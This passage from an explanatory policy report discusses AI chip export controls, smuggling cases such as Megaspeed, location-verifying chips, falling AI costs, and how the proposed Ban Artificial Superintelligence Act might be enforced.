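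The rule also depends on where the customer is based, regardless of which model they run. A criminal in France could rent a server and load a dangerous model without breaking the rule. It also formally abolished the Biden administration's export category for model weights, so American export law now focuses on controlling chips. To stop people from running particular models, a government would have to add rules about what chip owners may host.

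### Smuggled and rented chips

Restricted chips still reach China, but estimates of how many vary widely because they use different kinds of evidence. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, counted only chips named in public documents. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS says these totals are almost certainly too low.

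Criminal charges suggest a much larger trade. According to FDD (2026), American prosecutors in March 2026 accused three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025. A firm in Bangkok reportedly received at least about that much equipment. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Comparing power needs with local capacity would not help check a buyer's story about a downloaded file, because storing the file takes almost no electricity.

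Trade statistics also suggest that billions of dollars' worth of chips were smuggled into China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons, so the $3.2 billion difference does not prove smuggling.

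Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington. In June 2026 its customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" and worth S$16.7 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another falsely declared shipment. Together, the two seizures were worth less than 1% of the earlier gap in the trade figures.

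The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented many of them to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which was generally legal at the time. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, but did not say how many were at each location. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

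Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials. The department did not put Megaspeed and six other companies on a trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, after the press had reported on the case. Chip controls are of little use if the government hesitates to enforce them.

Chinese developers have also gone abroad to use chips in other countries. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models in data centres there and bring the models home. The data and the finished weights fitted in a suitcase, so only the chips had to stay in Malaysia.

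Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Even with these chips, Chinese companies have much less computing power than American companies. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 sales, would give the United States twelve times China's computing power in 2027 instead of six. Part of the American lead would exist without any controls, because American companies spend more.

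Chip controls can still work despite leaks that would defeat a ban on a file. Anyone who gets one copy of a model can make a million more, but a smuggler who wants more chips, or needs to replace one that fails, has to smuggle those too. However, Moonshot published a model that was only about two months behind the best public closed models, despite having limited computing power.

### Chips that report their location

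Inspectors cannot easily tell whether a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is still there. Some lawmakers therefore want chips to report their own location. One method relies on the time a message takes to travel:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, which shows that the reply came from that chip.
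4. The server measures how long the reply took.

A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. If a chip's reply reaches the server ten milliseconds after the server sent its request, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres on the round trip, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Hong Kong would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur over fibre. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

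A smuggler could extract the key and let another device answer from Malaysia. As with pay-television cards, extracting the key might take a well-equipped laboratory, and the smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip if each had its own key. Disconnecting the chips from the internet would be easier. The authorities would then notice that the chips had stopped replying, but would not know where they were.

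The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some way of detecting whether exported chips have been diverted. In March 2026, a House committee approved a version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. The department could choose location signals, inspections or declarations by the company that owns the chips. Negotiators are considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, whose final text is due in December.

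Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the bill's call for "periodic" inspections because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. She argues that visits should be random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the Megaspeed case supports her concern. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

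The industry disagrees about whether location signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

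Some of the necessary technology already exists. The H100's protected mode for model weights also lets the chip sign a statement about its identity and software. In late 2025 Nvidia announced optional software for owners to monitor their chips. A smuggler would not install optional software, so the remaining steps are to make reporting compulsory and to test it against people trying to defeat it.

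Reporting what a chip is doing would be harder. A chip could record how much work it does, which would help inspectors find undeclared training runs. It could also send a fingerprint of the model it loads, but people could alter the weights slightly to avoid a match, as they can with models on Civitai. Such reports would also reveal a great deal about every honest customer's business. The Chip Security Act covers only the location of chips that leave the United States.

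### Smaller models and scattered chips

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. If that continues, limits on data-centre chips would delay a dangerous ability's arrival on home computers by about a year. The delay might be shorter for an ability that needs little general knowledge, and longer for lengthy, complicated tasks, which standard tests measure poorly.

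Compression has a smaller effect. Storing the trillion-parameter model at two bits per parameter instead of four would cut it to 250 gigabytes. It would then fit on four 80-gigabyte accelerators instead of seven, but it would make more mistakes.

A developer could also avoid attention by spreading a training run over several small sites. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange their results after every step, and each step takes seconds. A full set of 16-bit updates for a trillion-parameter model is two terabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to send at ten gigabits per second. This makes ordinary training impractical between distant sites. Researchers have found ways to let each site work alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results.

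The November rule addresses some of this by adding together "linked" data centres that share resources as a unit. But separate copies of a finished model do not have to communicate with each other. An attacker could run a hundred copies on rented servers in a hundred places, and no server owner would see more than one.

New export rules also cannot bring back chips already abroad. If all of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had 80 gigabytes of memory, they could run 17,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Those chips will take years to wear out or become too slow to be worth their electricity.

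China is also building up its own chip production. In Rhodium Group's strict-enforcement scenario, how fast this production grows makes the biggest difference to the American lead in computing power by 2030. The United States would have 17 times China's computing power if Chinese production grew slowly, but only five times if it grew quickly. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to become self-reliant. Supporters of the controls answer that the next few years matter most, because AI may soon help to build its own successors. If they are right, even a temporary lead would be valuable.

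### The falling price of a given ability

The price of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI research summarised in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The figure is based on the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

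The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Two years later, the price is falling by a factor of 4.7 a year. The table applies both rates to a task that costs $1,000,000 today.

| Years from now | Cost if it falls 13-fold a year | Cost if it falls 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $77,000 | $213,000 |
| 2 | $5,900 | $45,000 |
| 3 | $455 | $9,600 |

At the average rate, almost anyone could afford a project in three years that only a large organisation can afford today. At the slower rate, a determined individual could still afford it by then.

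In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. These figures measure the price of using AI, not the hardware required to run it. OpenAI hosted both models, so customers still depended on its servers, and it could refuse their requests.

Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits or serve more customers from each server. Roodman and Bye found that the price of computing power has fallen much more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year, but that better methods account for only a factor of three.

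Users also may not have seen the full benefit. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per completed task had stopped falling over the period he could measure. Newer models reason at length before they answer, and their token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Zhu measured what buyers spent on tasks, whereas Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that could reach a fixed score. A person who wants one specific dangerous ability is closer to the case Roodman and Bye studied.

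Better methods weaken any rule with a fixed hardware limit. If efficiency improves threefold a year, two years from now 760 H100s will do as much as about 6,800 do today. A government would have to keep lowering the limit to get the same effect, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under the rule.

### Enforcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US bill that would require control over both chips and copies. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not passed, would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Violators could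 face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

The agency could do much of this work in data centres, but each of its main duties also covers computers it could not find there.

| Duty under the Act | What the agency could enforce through data centres | What would require searching private machines |
|---|---|---|
| Banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development | Large training runs | Fine-tuning of downloaded models |
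| Banning deployment | Public services and large groups of agents | A copy running on someone's own server |
| Monitoring advanced AI at every stage | Models in development and hosted models | Downloaded copies |
| Supervising the removal of dangerous abilities | Hosted models, where one change affects every user | Unchanged copies that people have kept |
| Supervising the destruction of superintelligent systems | Weights and backups on known servers | Copies on private disks |

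The pause would be the easiest duty to enforce. A leading training run needs tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity for months. The companies that can afford one also have much to lose. Inspectors could compare chip sales with declared data centres, check electricity use and require cloud companies to report their largest customers. Developers might still split their work among small sites, but training would take longer, and many employees would have to keep the secret.

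A duty to destroy copies would be the hardest to enforce, because a stored copy needs no accelerators. Someone could keep the trillion-parameter model on a portable drive, encrypt it so that it looked like random data, and wait for suitable hardware to become cheaper. American police usually need a warrant to search a particular place, based on evidence about that place, and a drive in a drawer produces none. To look for copies systematically, the government would have to put a search program on every computer, and people who control their own machines could remove it.

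The Act's definition of superintelligence would make even the data-centre work difficult. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes systems capable of planning and carrying out the overthrow of the government. Inspectors could not identify these abilities from a data centre's electricity use. The agency would have to test each model, including what it could do after fine-tuning, and developers might dispute the results.

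Sanders's separate bill of March 2026, which would halt the construction of AI data centres, uses criteria that are easier to measure. According to Legisletter's *S. 4214*, it covers sites above 20 megawatts that either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of equipment or use liquid cooling. Inspectors can check those features without examining any software. But the features don't show how dangerous a model is, and a site that trains weather models could meet the definition. A workable version of the superintelligence ban could use physical limits like these to decide which sites to inspect, and tests to decide which models to stop.

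Enforcement would depend above all on acting before anyone released or stole the weights. If a superintelligent model existed only on its developer's servers, the agency could use the company's records and staff to find and destroy every copy, which it could not do after a public release. A pause on training would also slow the improvement of small models, because many of them learn from larger ones.

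The agency would also have no authority over data centres in other countries. The Act would therefore direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere. Export controls can reduce the number of chips a foreign developer has, but they cannot make its government inspect the chips already in the country. A Chinese developer that trained such a model on domestic, smuggled or rented chips could publish it, and the agency would then face the same problem of private copies in the United States.
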